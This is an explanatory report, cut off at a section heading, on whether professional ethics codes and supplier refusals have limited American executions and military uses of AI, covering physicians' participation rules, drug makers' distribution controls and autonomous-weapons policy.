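# Can Professional Ethics Codes Constrain State Use of AI for Lethal Purposes?

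## What is a professional ethics code, and how could it limit a state?

States that execute prisoners or fight wars rely on people they do not command. A prison that carries out a lethal injection needs drugs that private companies make for hospitals, and someone who can insert an intravenous line. An army that picks targets with the help of artificial intelligence (AI) needs software, and much of the best software comes from a few private firms. These people and companies sometimes refuse to help. American doctors' associations have told their members not to take part in executions, drug makers have objected to prisons' use of their products, and some AI researchers, employees and companies have turned down military work. The question is whether such refusals, and the written norms behind them, can limit what a state does once it has decided to kill or coerce.

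### Codes and other kinds of rule

A professional ethics code is a written standard of conduct that an occupation's own body sets for its members. For example, the American Medical Association's code bars physicians from taking part in executions. Ethics codes and other rules with similar aims differ in who can punish a breach and how severely, though people often confuse them.

| Kind of rule | Who writes it | Whom it binds | What a breach costs |
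|---|---|---|---|
| Law | A legislature, or an agency acting under its authority | Everyone in the jurisdiction, officials usually included | A fine, prison, a lawsuit or a court order |
| Licence condition | A licensing board, under a statute | Holders of the licence | Suspension or loss of the right to practise |
| Professional ethics code | The occupation's own body | Its members | Censure, expulsion, a damaged reputation |
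| Company usage policy | The company that supplies the product | Customers who accept its terms | Loss of access to the product |
| Contract term | The parties to the contract | Those parties only | Termination or damages |
| Personal pledge | The person who makes it | That person | Embarrassment and a bad conscience |

A rule's enforcement mechanism is whatever penalises people for breaking it, and a code's own mechanism tends to be weak. An association can expel a doctor, but the doctor may go on practising because a state board issues the licence. Enforcement is stronger when another body adopts the code, such as a board that treats a breach as misconduct or an employer that writes the code into its contracts.

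Several of these rules applied to one purchase in Oklahoma around the start of 2011. Marris's *Death-Row Drug Dilemma* describes how the state's prisons obtained pentobarbital, a sedative, for executions. A prison spokesman said that a private pharmacist, whom the state would not name, supplied it without a prescription and apparently for cash. The head of the Oklahoma Pharmacists Association replied that state law required a physician's prescription. He could not say whether the pharmacist had acted ethically, because his association had never taken a stand. Any member of the American Medical Association who wrote the prescription would have broken its rule and risked their reputation. Lundbeck, the drug's only American manufacturer, sent the state a formal objection, but its spokeswoman admitted that the company had no legal control over the matter. The pharmacy statute was the only one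 of these rules with the force of law.

Contract terms can also restrict the supplier. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump told national security agencies to make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system on which American forces depend.

### How a refusal reaches the state

Refusal here means withholding labour, goods or services from a state use that the refuser considers wrong. It can affect the state in four ways.

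A profession's refusal may deprive the state of labour or goods. If no qualified person will insert the needle or build the software, officials have to train someone else, lower their standards or wait. Supply of goods is often concentrated, so one supplier's refusal can have a much larger effect than one doctor's. Hospira, an Illinois company, was for some time the only source of sodium thiopental in the United States, the anaesthetic that most executing states relied on. Either kind of refusal can fail through defection, when a member of the refusing group supplies what the rest withhold, or through a workaround, when the state reaches the same end without the group.

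A refusal may also remove the appearance of legitimacy. Lethal injection looks like a hospital procedure, and officials seem to value it partly for that reason. According to an Amnesty International report that Marris cites, Chinese officials have called injection "cleaner, safer and more convenient". When the medical profession declares that execution is not part of medicine, that appearance is harder to maintain, even if the prison finds someone willing to give the injection.

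Finally, a refusal may prompt courts and legislatures to act. A judge can ask whether the state can still carry out a sentence humanely without the professionals who refused. Legislators can write the professional norm into law, but they can also pass laws that protect professionals who break it.

Five things can then happen to the state's practice. It may stop. It may slow while officials look for replacements, as some executions did during the thiopental shortage of 2010. It may change method, as when Oklahoma replaced thiopental with pentobarbital. It may become less visible, as with the purchase from the unnamed pharmacist. Or it may go on unchanged, as when prisons used Hospira's drug in executions for years even though the company regularly told every state that it disapproved. Two or three of these can happen together, as they did in Oklahoma.

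Crediting any of these results to a refusal is harder than it looks. Hospira suspended production in the summer of 2009 because its supplier had stopped making the active ingredient, a decision that Marris does not connect with executions. The company gave up the drug for good only in early 2011, after the Italian government demanded a guarantee that no thiopental from a planned plant near Milan would be used in executions. Attributing every delayed execution from 2009 onwards to conscience would therefore overlook the supply failure.

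### How lethal injection works

Jay Chapman, then Oklahoma's chief medical examiner, devised the standard American method of lethal injection in 1977 because he wanted something more humane than the electric chair or the firing squad. He chose three drugs to be given in sequence: sodium thiopental, an anaesthetic that makes the prisoner unconscious; pancuronium bromide, which paralyses the body, including the breathing muscles; and potassium chloride, which stops the heart. No scientific panel worked on the protocol and no peer-reviewed journal published it, yet most of the states that execute by injection copied it. By early 2011, according to Marris's figures, injection accounted for 1,064 of the 1,238 executions in the United States since 1976.

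The sequence depends on the anaesthetic. If too little of it reaches the bloodstream, because the line has slipped out of the vein or someone has measured the dose wrongly, the prisoner may suffocate while awake and then feel the potassium burn. The paralytic keeps the body still, so witnesses may notice nothing. Marris mentions a study suggesting that some prisoners were aware as their lungs and hearts stopped. Somebody therefore has to place an intravenous line, sometimes in veins damaged by age or drug use, prepare the doses, and judge whether the prisoner is unconscious before the second drug goes in. Nurses and anaesthetists, unlike prison guards, do this kind of work every day.

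The drugs ordinarily move through a medical supply chain. Manufacturers sell them to wholesalers or directly to pharmacies, a doctor prescribes them, and a pharmacist dispenses them. A prison that obtains them this way needs the cooperation of several people, any of whom may refuse. A manufacturer can keep its drug from prisons by ceasing to make it, but patients who need the drug then lose it too.

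### Military and coercive uses of AI

Much military AI is decision support, software that sorts information or proposes an action for a person to approve. In Undark's *The Military's Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence*, Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University describes programs that scan satellite images and flag changes, such as newly arrived military trucks, for an analyst to check. The article also covers a Pentagon project to pool data from ships, aircraft and satellites, which would let a crew fire at a target its own radar had not detected. Soldiers call the steps from finding a target to striking it the kill chain. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, AI in the 2026 war in Iran was already automating or advising on steps before and after anyone fires a weapon.

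Even when a human gives the final approval, it is not entirely clear who made the decision. French, in *War and Technology*, warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's judgement over one's own or another person's. French cites an experiment in which commercial pilots used a flight-planning tool that sometimes gave bad advice. Faced with an uncertain problem, 40% of them reasoned less or not at all and deferred to the faulty recommendation, although they had the means to check it. In a military version of the task, the computer's route could always be greatly improved, but pilots tended to accept it without question. The software in those studies was far cruder than today's, but people may well scrutinize a system less when it is right more often. Speed makes the problem worse. At a congressional hearing in September, witnesses said that AI target recommendations leave people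 less time to intervene, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

Once activated, a lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. The main American policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09 of the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025). The department issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (DefenseScoop, 2023) gives the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the revision dropped the word "human" before "operator" and otherwise kept the 2012 definition.

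The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes a weapon of this kind as having the human "out of the loop". With a human on the loop, an operator watches the weapon and can halt an attack. With a human in the loop, the weapon is semi-autonomous and strikes only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

The boundaries between these categories are not always clear. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a formation of tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt them down one at a time, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the commander chose. A weapon's category also depends on how it is used. The Altius, a drone made by the American arms company Anduril, can run an entire mission by itself, but the company's chief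 executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. The same drone would count as autonomous if its users let it act alone.

American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service points out, although a number of news reports have said it does. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the government has described "appropriate" as deliberately flexible. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. Some systems are exempt, including supervised weapons that target objects, not people, to defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks. The deputy secretary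 can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

Directive 3000.09 is a rule that a department made for itself and can rewrite. In terms of the table above, it is neither a statute nor a professional code. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the latest order to update it came on June 5, 2026, when NSPM-11 gave the department 90 days to do so and required a review every year after that. Five days later, the Senate's armed services committee approved its own rules for inclusion in the annual defence bill. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) says these rules stress human judgement while urging the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

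The 2023 text of the directive applies only to weapon systems, and software that only recommends targets seems to fall outside it. CSIS argues that the software-run kill chain should itself be treated as a weapon system. Until the department accepts that view or a similar one, a company could pledge not to work on autonomous weapons, as the directive defines them, and still sell targeting software without breaking the pledge.

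Mass surveillance belongs with these uses because it is coercive, though it need not kill anyone. A state gathers records on a whole population (phone locations, camera footage, messages) and searches them for people of interest. This once took more staff than most governments could afford to hire. AI now does much of the reading and watching, and officials can follow up with an arrest, a deportation or a threat. Researchers may contribute to this without meaning to. David Danks, a professor of data science and philosophy at the University of California, San Diego, told Undark that he had helped to develop an algorithm for studying the structure of the brain. He said the intelligence community was probably using it, because communication inside the brain resembles communication within a terrorist cell. In NSPM-11 the White House ruled out "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", which leaves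 open any surveillance the law allows. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons are the two uses that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, would not permit the Pentagon.

Executions are a useful comparison because, over decades, doctors withheld their labour and drug makers withheld their products from states determined to continue executing people. Executions are also few and public enough for researchers to count each one and notice a delay or a change of drug. Most military uses of AI are newer, and governments keep many of the details secret.

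## Did medical ethics keep doctors out of executions?

The American Medical Association (AMA) issued its rule against taking part in executions in 1980, three years after an Oklahoma medical examiner devised lethal injection. Some doctors have continued to take part, but the rule has had effects. In California in 2006, two doctors withdrew hours before an execution, forcing the state to call it off. In North Carolina a year later, prison officials could not find a doctor willing to risk professional discipline by helping. In both states, the doctors' refusal mattered because a court or a licensing board had given it force.

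### What the codes forbid

The American Medical Association's (AMA) policy on executions takes no position on the death penalty itself, according to the association's newspaper, American Medical News (2004). Doctors may hold any view on capital punishment but may not participate in it. The rule is now Opinion 9.7.3 of the AMA's ethics code. The AMA's *Capital Punishment* defines participation as doing anything that would directly cause the prisoner's death, would help or supervise another person in causing it, or could automatically set an execution going. The opinion then lists examples, and many of the forbidden acts closely resemble permitted ones.

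| Matter | Forbidden | Permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Death | Monitoring vital signs, on site or remotely | Certifying death after another person has declared it |
| Presence | Attending or observing as a physician | Witnessing in a wholly non-professional capacity, including at the prisoner's own request |
| Sedatives | Prescribing or giving them as part of the execution procedure | Giving them beforehand, at the prisoner's request, to relieve pain or anxiety |
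| Mental competence | Determining that a prisoner is fit to be executed; treating a prisoner to restore fitness, unless the state has commuted the sentence | Testifying about diagnoses that bear on fitness; relieving extreme suffering from psychosis |
| Technique | Giving technical advice; choosing injection sites; starting intravenous lines; prescribing, preparing or giving the drugs; testing equipment; supervising the team | Nothing |

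The difference between declaring and certifying death matters because someone who declares death has to check for signs of life, and finding any amounts to telling the executioners to carry on. Certifying a death that another person has already declared doesn't help them in this way. California's protocol did not follow this distinction. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's *Morales v. Hickman* (2006), the prison kept a physician on hand to pronounce the time of death.

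Other health occupations have similar rules. The American Nurses Association's *Capital Punishment and Nurse Participation in Capital Punishment* (2024) explains that nurses have had one since 1983, and that since 2016 the association has gone further than the AMA by also opposing the death penalty. Prison doctors are the ones a warden would find it easiest to ask, and the American College of Correctional Physicians' *Non-Participation in Executions* reaffirms a 1998 code that bars members from taking part in "any aspect" of an execution. The American Society of Anesthesiologists supports the AMA's position, and the national association of emergency medical technicians adopted a statement on the subject in 2006.

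### Who can punish a doctor

Membership in these associations is voluntary, and most American doctors do not belong to the AMA. The penalties that can end a career come from state licensing boards and the boards that issue the specialist certificates hospitals look for.

State law mostly allowed or required doctors at executions. O'Reilly (2006) reported that only two states barred them altogether. Stein reported in the Washington Post in 2010 (*Doctors' association draws line on lethal injections*) that about half of the 35 states with executions required a doctor to be present.

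A 1909 North Carolina law required a physician to attend each execution and certify it. In January 2007 the state's medical board, which licenses doctors, adopted a statement modelled on the American Medical Association's rule and tried to make it compatible with the 1909 law. The board would not discipline doctors merely for being present, but those who facilitated the execution by word or act would risk their licences. Less than three weeks later, the governor and the Council of State approved a new execution protocol that required a physician to monitor the prisoner's essential body functions. The board's statement prohibited such monitoring, so no doctor could comply with both.

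The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *North Carolina Department of Correction v. North Carolina Medical Board* recounts that on March 6 the corrections department told a court it could not execute Allen Holman on March 9 as scheduled, because no physician was willing to risk discipline. The court cancelled the date. The licensing board's threat had stopped an execution within seven weeks, which the AMA's opinion had not done in 27 years.

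The department sued the board the same day. A trial judge held in September 2007 that the 1909 law overrode the board's policy, as American Medical News (2007) reported, and in May 2009 the state supreme court agreed by four votes to three. According to American Medical News' *N.C. court overturns ban on doctor participation in executions* (2009), the majority reasoned that it made no sense to require a physician and then insist that this person merely occupy space. The board had only the powers the legislature had given it, the majority said, and could not use them to defeat another of the legislature's commands. The AMA's president complained that the court seemed to think it could set doctors' ethics for them. The AMA's rule remained in place, but the licensing board could no longer enforce it.

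North Carolina has not executed anyone since August 2006. The Clearinghouse attributes the long pause to reasons unrelated to the medical board, so the board's threat explains at most the period up to the 2009 ruling. The North Carolina Medical Board's *Position Statements* (2026), updated in July, has no entry on executions in its table of contents. Its introduction warns doctors not to assume that silence on a subject means there is no enforceable standard, though the supreme court has left the board little to enforce on executions.

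No other board had such a policy, and none seemed to be considering one. In Georgia, a group of physicians asked their state board to punish doctors who helped with executions, but the Georgia Supreme Court ruled in January 2008 that the group lacked standing. Deborah Denno, a law professor at Fordham University, told American Medical News that most boards had been "very passive" and that the North Carolina decision would probably discourage them further.

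Some legislatures have passed safe-harbour laws, which stop licensing boards from disciplining professionals who help with executions. Georgia's statute rules out any challenge to a medical licence on that ground, and Oregon's provides that assisting is not grounds for discipline. North Carolina passed its own in 2013, four years after its medical board lost in court. Other states achieve the same result by declaring that an execution is not the practice of medicine, which puts it outside a medical board's authority. Black and Sade (2007) argue in *Lethal Injection and Physicians* that doctors who use medical knowledge and skill remain bound by medical ethics whether or not a statute calls the work medicine. They may well be right, but a licensing board still has to follow the statute.

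Certificates are harder for a legislature to protect than licences, because a private body issues them. In February 2010 the American Board of Anesthesiology made the AMA's rule a condition of certification. Anaesthesiologists can hold a licence without the certificate, but most hospitals insist on it, so losing it could end a hospital career. Stein reported that the board had decided to revoke the certificate of anyone who took part, but under the board's *Anesthesiologists and Capital Punishment* (2014), certificates only "may be revoked" if the board determines that a member participated.

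The threat seems to have frightened at least some doctors. One anaesthesiologist who had advised prison officials on doses told Stein that it would deter him, and none of the doctors who criticised the policy would give their names. There had rarely been such evidence that the AMA's rule had an effect. But the policy covers only one specialty, so a prison can ask a surgeon or an emergency physician instead. The board also has to find out who took part, which is difficult where a secrecy law hides the execution team's identities.

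No anaesthesiologist had faced discipline when Stein wrote. The policy was still in place in 2025, and there appears to be no public case of an American doctor ever losing a licence or certificate over an execution.

### Two doctors withdraw in California

California planned to execute Michael Morales, who had raped and murdered a 17-year-old girl, at 12:01 a.m. on February 21, 2006. He sued in January, and his lawyers argued that prison staff could not be relied on to keep him unconscious while they injected the second and third drugs. In effect, the lawyers were asking for executions to involve more medical skill.

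The case went to Jeremy Fogel, a federal judge who had turned down two similar claims. This time he had the prison's records, which suggested that in at least six earlier executions the prisoner's breathing might not have stopped when it should have. Fogel considered postponing the execution but felt bound to look for a way to let it proceed, as he later explained in *In the Eye of the Storm* (Fogel, 2008). On February 14 he gave the state a choice. It could execute Morales with barbiturates alone, which would remove the risk of severe pain, or it could keep the three drugs and have someone trained in anaesthesia make sure he was unconscious. If the state did neither, the execution would wait for a full hearing.

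California chose to keep the three drugs and recruited two anaesthesiologists, who asked for anonymity. The state had picked that option itself, though news reports tended to say the judge had ordered doctors into the execution chamber. Up to then, neither side had raised medical ethics in court. The medical associations protested as soon as the arrangement became public.

Morales appealed, arguing that a doctor who could only watch would be useless to him. The Ninth Circuit rejected the appeal on February 19, explaining that the doctors would have authority, alone or with the injection team, to "immediately place or return Morales into an unconscious state". Prison officials handed this opinion to the two anaesthesiologists on the evening of February 20, three or four hours before the scheduled execution. According to *Morales v. Tilton* (Fogel, 2006), officials had apparently told them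 that they would only observe. They now understood that if Morales woke up, they might have to put him under again so that the killing could continue. *California Indefinitely Postpones Execution* (Silberner, 2006) broadcast the statement that a prison spokesman read out for them at 2:30 a.m., in which they called any such intervention "clearly" unethical.

The AMA's rule would have kept the two doctors out much earlier, because it forbids attending an execution as a physician or monitoring a prisoner's vital signs. They had agreed to take part, and withdrew only when they learned that they might have to intervene. It is hard to tell how much the protests of the preceding week influenced them. The president of the anaesthesiologists' society said he was delighted that they had changed their minds.

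The state then asked to use barbiturates alone after all. Fogel agreed that afternoon, but because nobody had had time to examine the new plan, he required that someone with a California licence to give intravenous medication inject the drug directly into the line, inside the chamber. The prison's practice was to inject from an adjoining room. The state did not go ahead, and the two sides have disputed whether it could not find such a person or chose not to.

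Fogel's order of February 14 gave the two doctors' refusal its force. California's ordinary protocol did not include an anaesthesiologist, so without that order the prison would have executed Morales in the usual way, regardless of the doctors' views. The order made their participation a condition of using the three drugs and provided for an automatic stay if it was not met. The order of February 21 then blocked the quickest way to proceed without them. Even so, as Fogel pointed out, the state could have avoided the problem by choosing barbiturates a week earlier.

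California has not scheduled an execution since, and Governor Gavin Newsom imposed a formal moratorium in 2019, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Twenty Years Since the Last Scheduled Execution in California*. The doctors' withdrawal directly caused the cancellation of one execution date. It also led to the hearing at which Fogel learned that the execution team had almost no training, its records were incomplete, and the chamber was too dim to see the prisoner properly. Those findings kept executions on hold well after the two anaesthesiologists withdrew. In December 2006 Fogel wrote that the system was "broken, but it can be fixed", and that the Constitution did not necessarily require a medical professional. He reasoned that a more reliable method of delivering the drugs would reduce the need for one, which implies that the doctors had leverage because the prison carried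 out executions badly.

A week after the cancelled execution, one of the two, Robert Singler, attended a meeting about the protocol at the governor's office, where he recommended dropping the second and third drugs. Officials rejected the idea. Singler later served as the state's principal medical expert. His recommendation might have made executions less cruel, but the AMA also forbids doctors from giving technical advice on executions.

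### What happened when courts stopped asking for doctors

Missouri had the same difficulty that summer. A federal judge, Fernando Gaitan, ordered the state to have a board-certified anaesthesiologist ensure that prisoners were properly sedated. According to a court filing quoted in KevinMD's *Missouri can't find a doctor for executions* (2006), the state wrote to 298 anaesthesiologists in Missouri and southern Illinois to ask whether they would take part. It did not find one who would. The president of the anaesthesiologists' society had just told his members to "steer clear", as the Lawrence Journal-World's *Anesthesiologist counsels against role in executions* reported. He argued in a message that the courts had created the problem and that his profession had no duty to solve it.

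This refusal was wider than California's, but it stopped executions for less time. In 2007 a federal appeals court reversed Gaitan and held that Missouri's protocol was constitutional without an anaesthesiologist. The state no longer needed its anaesthesiologists, who had not changed their minds, and it resumed executions in 2009.

The Supreme Court made the same point nationally in *Baze v. Rees* (2008), which upheld Kentucky's three-drug method. The prisoners had argued that a trained professional should monitor the anaesthetic. Chief Justice John Roberts replied that Kentucky law and the profession's own guidelines barred anaesthesiologists from taking part in executions, so demanding one was really an objection to lethal injection itself. The profession's refusal, which had helped Morales, now counted against the prisoners. When doctors refuse to take part, a court can halt executions,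 as happened for a time in California, or conclude that the Constitution cannot require a doctor's participation. Since *Baze*, courts have generally done the latter.

A Tennessee case in 2025 went much the same way. Byron Black had an implanted defibrillator, and his lawyers feared it would keep shocking his heart as he died. A Nashville judge ordered the state to have the device switched off, which takes someone with medical training. The hospital that officials had in mind said it had never agreed to help. The state supreme court then set the order aside, and Tennessee executed Black on August 5 with the defibrillator still active.

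### The doctors who take part

Refusal is also far from universal. Neil Farber and colleagues (2001) asked 1,000 randomly chosen practising American doctors which tasks in a lethal injection they would be willing to perform. Of the 413 who replied, 41% said they would do at least one thing that the AMA forbids, and 25% said they would do five or more. Only 3% knew of any guidelines on the subject. Farber's group had earlier (2000) asked a similar sample whether such acts were acceptable for doctors in general, and 80% of the 482 who replied accepted at least one.

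These figures need some caution because more than half of each sample did not reply, and ticking a box on a survey is easier than taking part in an execution. Missouri's 298 letters are a better test of what specialists do when a state asks for their help, at least when their professional society is paying attention. The 3% is still striking, because the AMA had published its rule two decades before and nearly all the doctors who replied were unaware of it. Most of those who said they would help were therefore not knowingly defying their profession.

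In *When Law and Ethics Collide* (2006), the surgeon and writer Atul Gawande interviewed four doctors and a nurse who had together helped with at least 45 executions. None was a zealot for the death penalty, and most had drifted into the work. One doctor had agreed only to watch a heart monitor, but when the technicians failed to find a vein, everyone in the room turned to him and he put in the line himself. A doctor who agrees to a small task may be there when something larger goes wrong, and refusing to help at that point means watching a botched procedure continue. His story makes the AMA's ban on merely attending an execution seem less excessive.

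Another of the doctors, Carlo Musso of Georgia, let Gawande use his name. Musso opposed the death penalty but thought of a condemned prisoner as someone with a terminal illness whom a doctor should not abandon. Gawande took these reasons seriously but concluded that the law should keep doctors and nurses out of executions, and that if the state could not then execute people without cruelty, it should stop executing them.

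States also use people who are not doctors. Paramedics and technicians often insert the intravenous lines. In California, a registered nurse mixed the anaesthetic for many executions, regardless of the nurses' association's position. The nurse told the court, "We don't have training, really." States have also paid doctors and promised them anonymity, with mixed results. A surgeon who had supervised dozens of Missouri's executions testified anonymously in the case before Gaitan. He was dyslexic, sometimes transposed numbers, and had reduced the dose of the anaesthetic on his own authority. When respectable members of a profession refuse to take part, the state may end up with those who have fewer choices.

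### The argument for taking part

Musso's position is a form of harm reduction, the idea that if a bad thing is going to happen anyway, one may help to make it less bad. Sandeep Jauhar, a cardiologist, defended it in the *New York Times* in 2017. The philosophers Lawrence Nelson and Brandon Ashby had made a related case in 2011, prompted by the anaesthesiology board's new policy. Set out in steps, the argument goes roughly like this:

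1. The state will execute this prisoner whether or not a doctor helps.
2. Without skilled help, the prisoner is more likely to suffer severe pain.
3. A competent doctor would reduce that risk.
4. Relieving suffering is part of a doctor's job, even when the doctor cannot prevent death.
5. So a doctor may take part, and the profession should not punish one who does.

Fogel's findings support the claim about pain well, at least for California. The team there failed to set one of the two intravenous lines in a December 2005 execution and ignored the manufacturer's instructions for mixing the anaesthetic. It is also plausible that a good doctor would help, though the case of Missouri's surgeon shows that a medical degree is not enough.

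Whether an execution will happen anyway depends on the court. In California in February 2006, the state needed the two doctors, and Morales was not executed after they left. In Missouri after 2007, executions would have gone ahead without doctors. The harm-reduction argument is therefore weaker the more the state needs doctors, because that is when they have the most power to stop an execution. An individual doctor may not know which situation applies, and the two in California didn't know until they read the opinion.

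Critics dispute the premise about a doctor's job. Black and Sade argue that an execution harms the prisoner with no offsetting benefit, so no rationale can bring it within medicine. Sedating a dying patient relieves an illness, whereas sedating a waking prisoner so that potassium can stop the heart relieves pain but also assists the killing. The two California anaesthesiologists seem to have felt that difference when it was put to them plainly. Jack Lewin, who ran the California Medical Association, also raised the issue of trust, telling Silberner that prison doctors may have treated the condemned person for years and that prisoners will have reason to wonder what a doctor's visit is for.

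The broadest objection to doctors' participation is that it makes lethal injection look more like medical care, which may make people readier to tolerate it. The American Medical Association (AMA) made this argument to the Supreme Court in *Bucklew v. Precythe*, a Missouri case. Its brief, quoted in *AMA to Supreme Court*, calls medical involvement a "charade" that devalues life and makes ending it easier. If that is right, a doctor who spares one prisoner pain may help executions of others continue. This effect would be very hard to measure, though, and a prisoner about to be injected by an untrained guard might reasonably find little comfort in the argument.

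Nelson and Ashby's conclusion is narrower than the argument's last step. The Hastings Center's *Physician participation in lethal injection executions should not be banned* (2011) reports that they thought a certifying board would go too far by taking away a doctor's certificate, but accepted that a private association such as the AMA could censure or dismiss members who took part in executions. They would allow the penalties that do a doctor little harm and forbid the one that might end a career. A profession that accepted this compromise would keep its principle but lose most of its power to deter doctors from taking part.

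*Bucklew* also showed how medical ethics can disadvantage prisoners. Russell Bucklew had a rare disease that filled his throat with tumours, and he argued that lethal injection would make him choke on his own blood. Under the Supreme Court's rules, he had to show that another method would be significantly less painful, which required medical evidence. Sutton (2024), in *Bucklew v. Precythe Supreme Court May Weigh Medical Ethics the Death Penalty*, describes a doctor who had examined him and was then asked to compare the methods. The AMA's rule counts technical advice about executions as participation, even when the advice might spare the prisoner pain. In 2019 the Court ruled against Bucklew five to four, partly because he had not shown that his proposed alternative, nitrogen gas, would hurt much less, and Missouri executed him that October.

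## How did drug companies stop supplying executions?

In December 2001 Abbott Laboratories, which then sold the anaesthetic sodium thiopental in the United States, asked prison departments not to use it in executions. *Lethal Injection Then and Now* (Lain, 2026) explains that prisons could still get the drug through ordinary distributors because drug makers paid little attention to where their products ended up. By May 2016 every company with federal approval to make a potential execution drug had blocked its sale for that purpose. Some of these companies had objected all along, but before 2011 they lacked a way to keep their drugs out of prisons, and perhaps a strong enough reason to create one.

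### From Hospira to Pfizer

Hospira, which took over Abbott's hospital drugs in 2004, had planned to move thiopental production to Italy, partly because American inspectors had found numerous deficiencies at its ageing North Carolina factory. Italian officials demanded a guarantee against the drug's use in executions, and wanted Hospira to control it "all the way to the ultimate end user", according to a company statement quoted in DrBicuspid's *Politics prompt permanent end to U.S. Pentothal production* (2011). Bioscience Technology's *US company stops making key death penalty drug* (2011) reported a spokesman as saying that Hospira would not expose its employees or plants to liability in Italy if somebody diverted the drug. Hospira had no American plant that could make thiopental, and it gave up the drug on January 21, 2011.

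Hospira's decision to stop making sodium thiopental went further than the campaigners had asked. Hands Off Cain's *Excellent Decision by Hospira to Cease Production of Sodium Thiopental* (2011) explains that the Italian group would have settled for a medical-use clause in Hospira's sales contracts and an effort to keep the drug away from prisons. But leaving the market probably cost Hospira little. Few American hospitals, if any, still used thiopental, according to an Atlantic article excerpted in Hot Air's *Can Europe end the death penalty in America?* (2014).

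Meanwhile, six states had obtained thiopental from another supplier, Dream Pharma, a one-man business with an office at a west London driving school. Reprieve, a British human rights group, helped to expose the trade. British officials at first refused to restrict exports but banned the sale of thiopental to the United States before the end of 2010. A government spokesman said that all of Britain's trade in the drug with the United States was for executions, so the ban would not deprive patients of it.

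Prisons switched to pentobarbital, which the Danish company Lundbeck sold in America as Nembutal. Lundbeck objected to this use but kept selling to distributors. Laura Moye of Amnesty International USA said in Global Issues' *U.S.: Lethal Injection Treads Murky Ethical Waters* (2011) that she did not know how many times the drug changed hands before it reached a prison. Campaigners and investors pressed the company for months. In July 2011 it announced that it would supply all Nembutal directly to buyers through a single specialty pharmacy programme, which would refuse orders from prisons in states that were carrying out lethal injections. PharmaTimes' *Lundbeck moves to stop use of Nembutal for executions in USA* (2011) reported that each buyer first had to agree in writing not to pass the drug on.

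In December 2011 the European Union extended its rules on trade in instruments of torture and execution to cover some medicines. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 1352/2011* (2011) required permission to export short- and intermediate-acting barbiturate anaesthetics, including thiopental and pentobarbital. It ruled out a complete ban because hospitals need the drugs for anaesthesia and sedation, though many writers, including Lain, call it an export ban. Gallows, guillotines and electric chairs were on a separate list of goods that nobody could export. A newer regulation replaced this one in 2019 and kept a system of export permits.

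The 2011 rule's list did not include midazolam, a sedative that is not a barbiturate, or paralytics such as rocuronium bromide, so the rule did not apply when states later turned to these drugs. Keeping them from prisons depended on the companies, and other manufacturers followed Lundbeck's example.

On May 13, 2016, Pfizer announced controls to keep its drugs from being sold for executions. All 25 FDA-approved manufacturers of potential execution drugs had now declared their opposition, according to *Pfizer blocks sales of its drugs for executions* (Dyer, 2016). The announcement was perhaps less dramatic than the headlines suggested, since Pfizer had never been known as a supplier of executions (The Intercept, *Pfizer’s Death Penalty Ban Highlights the Black Market in Execution Drugs*, 2016). It had acquired several of the drugs by buying Hospira in 2015, and Hospira had already prohibited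 their use in executions. Pfizer's decision mattered mainly because it left no approved manufacturer willing to sell drugs for executions.

### How distribution controls work

A manufacturer that wants to keep supplying hospitals has to control what happens after its own sale. Pfizer's scheme, set out in Business &amp; Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA* (2016), covered seven drugs and worked in stages:

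1. Pfizer sold only to selected wholesalers, distributors and direct buyers.
2. Those firms had to agree not to resell the drugs to prisons for lethal injection.
3. Government buyers had to certify that they would use the drugs only for patients with a prescription.
4. Pfizer monitored the distribution of the seven drugs, and promised to act on any breach and to change its rules if they failed.

Government buyers also had to certify that the drugs were for their own use and that they would not pass them to anyone else, according to BioSpace's *Pfizer Joins 24 Other Companies in Blocking Use of 7 Drugs*. Without that promise, a state hospital could have bought the drugs legitimately and then given them to a prison.

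Lundbeck's programme was stricter because it cut out the ordinary wholesalers, a practice known in the trade as drop-shipping. Manufacturers used drop-shipping for about 9% of their products at the time, mostly expensive or difficult ones such as some cancer drugs, according to an Associated Press report in Pharmaceutical Processing World. One consultant said in the report that the system would also let Lundbeck prove it had done everything it could. Lundbeck did not guarantee that the drug would never reach a prison.

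If a drug reaches a prison anyway, the company can ask for it back. Naari, a Swiss firm that made thiopental in India, did so in 2012 after learning that Nebraska had some. Reprieve's director recounts in *Dealing with medicines misuse in execution by lethal injection* (Foa) that Naari had given the drug to a middleman, Chris Harris, to send to Africa for medical use, but he sold it to the Nebraska prison instead.

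These controls can fail in several ways. Buyers can lie to suppliers. Lain quotes an email in which an Ohio prison official told a colleague to pose as the Department of Mental Health when calling suppliers, and estimates that about half a dozen states have obtained drugs by deception. A distributor can also sell to a prison by mistake. Secrecy laws make both problems harder to detect, because a manufacturer that cannot learn who supplied a prison's drugs cannot tell which buyer broke its promise. In Arkansas, recklessly disclosing which company's drugs the state uses is now a felony, punishable by up to six years in prison. Finally, a contract between a manufacturer and a wholesaler may not bind a prison that never signed it, a question that two companies asked courts to settle.

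### Two states in court

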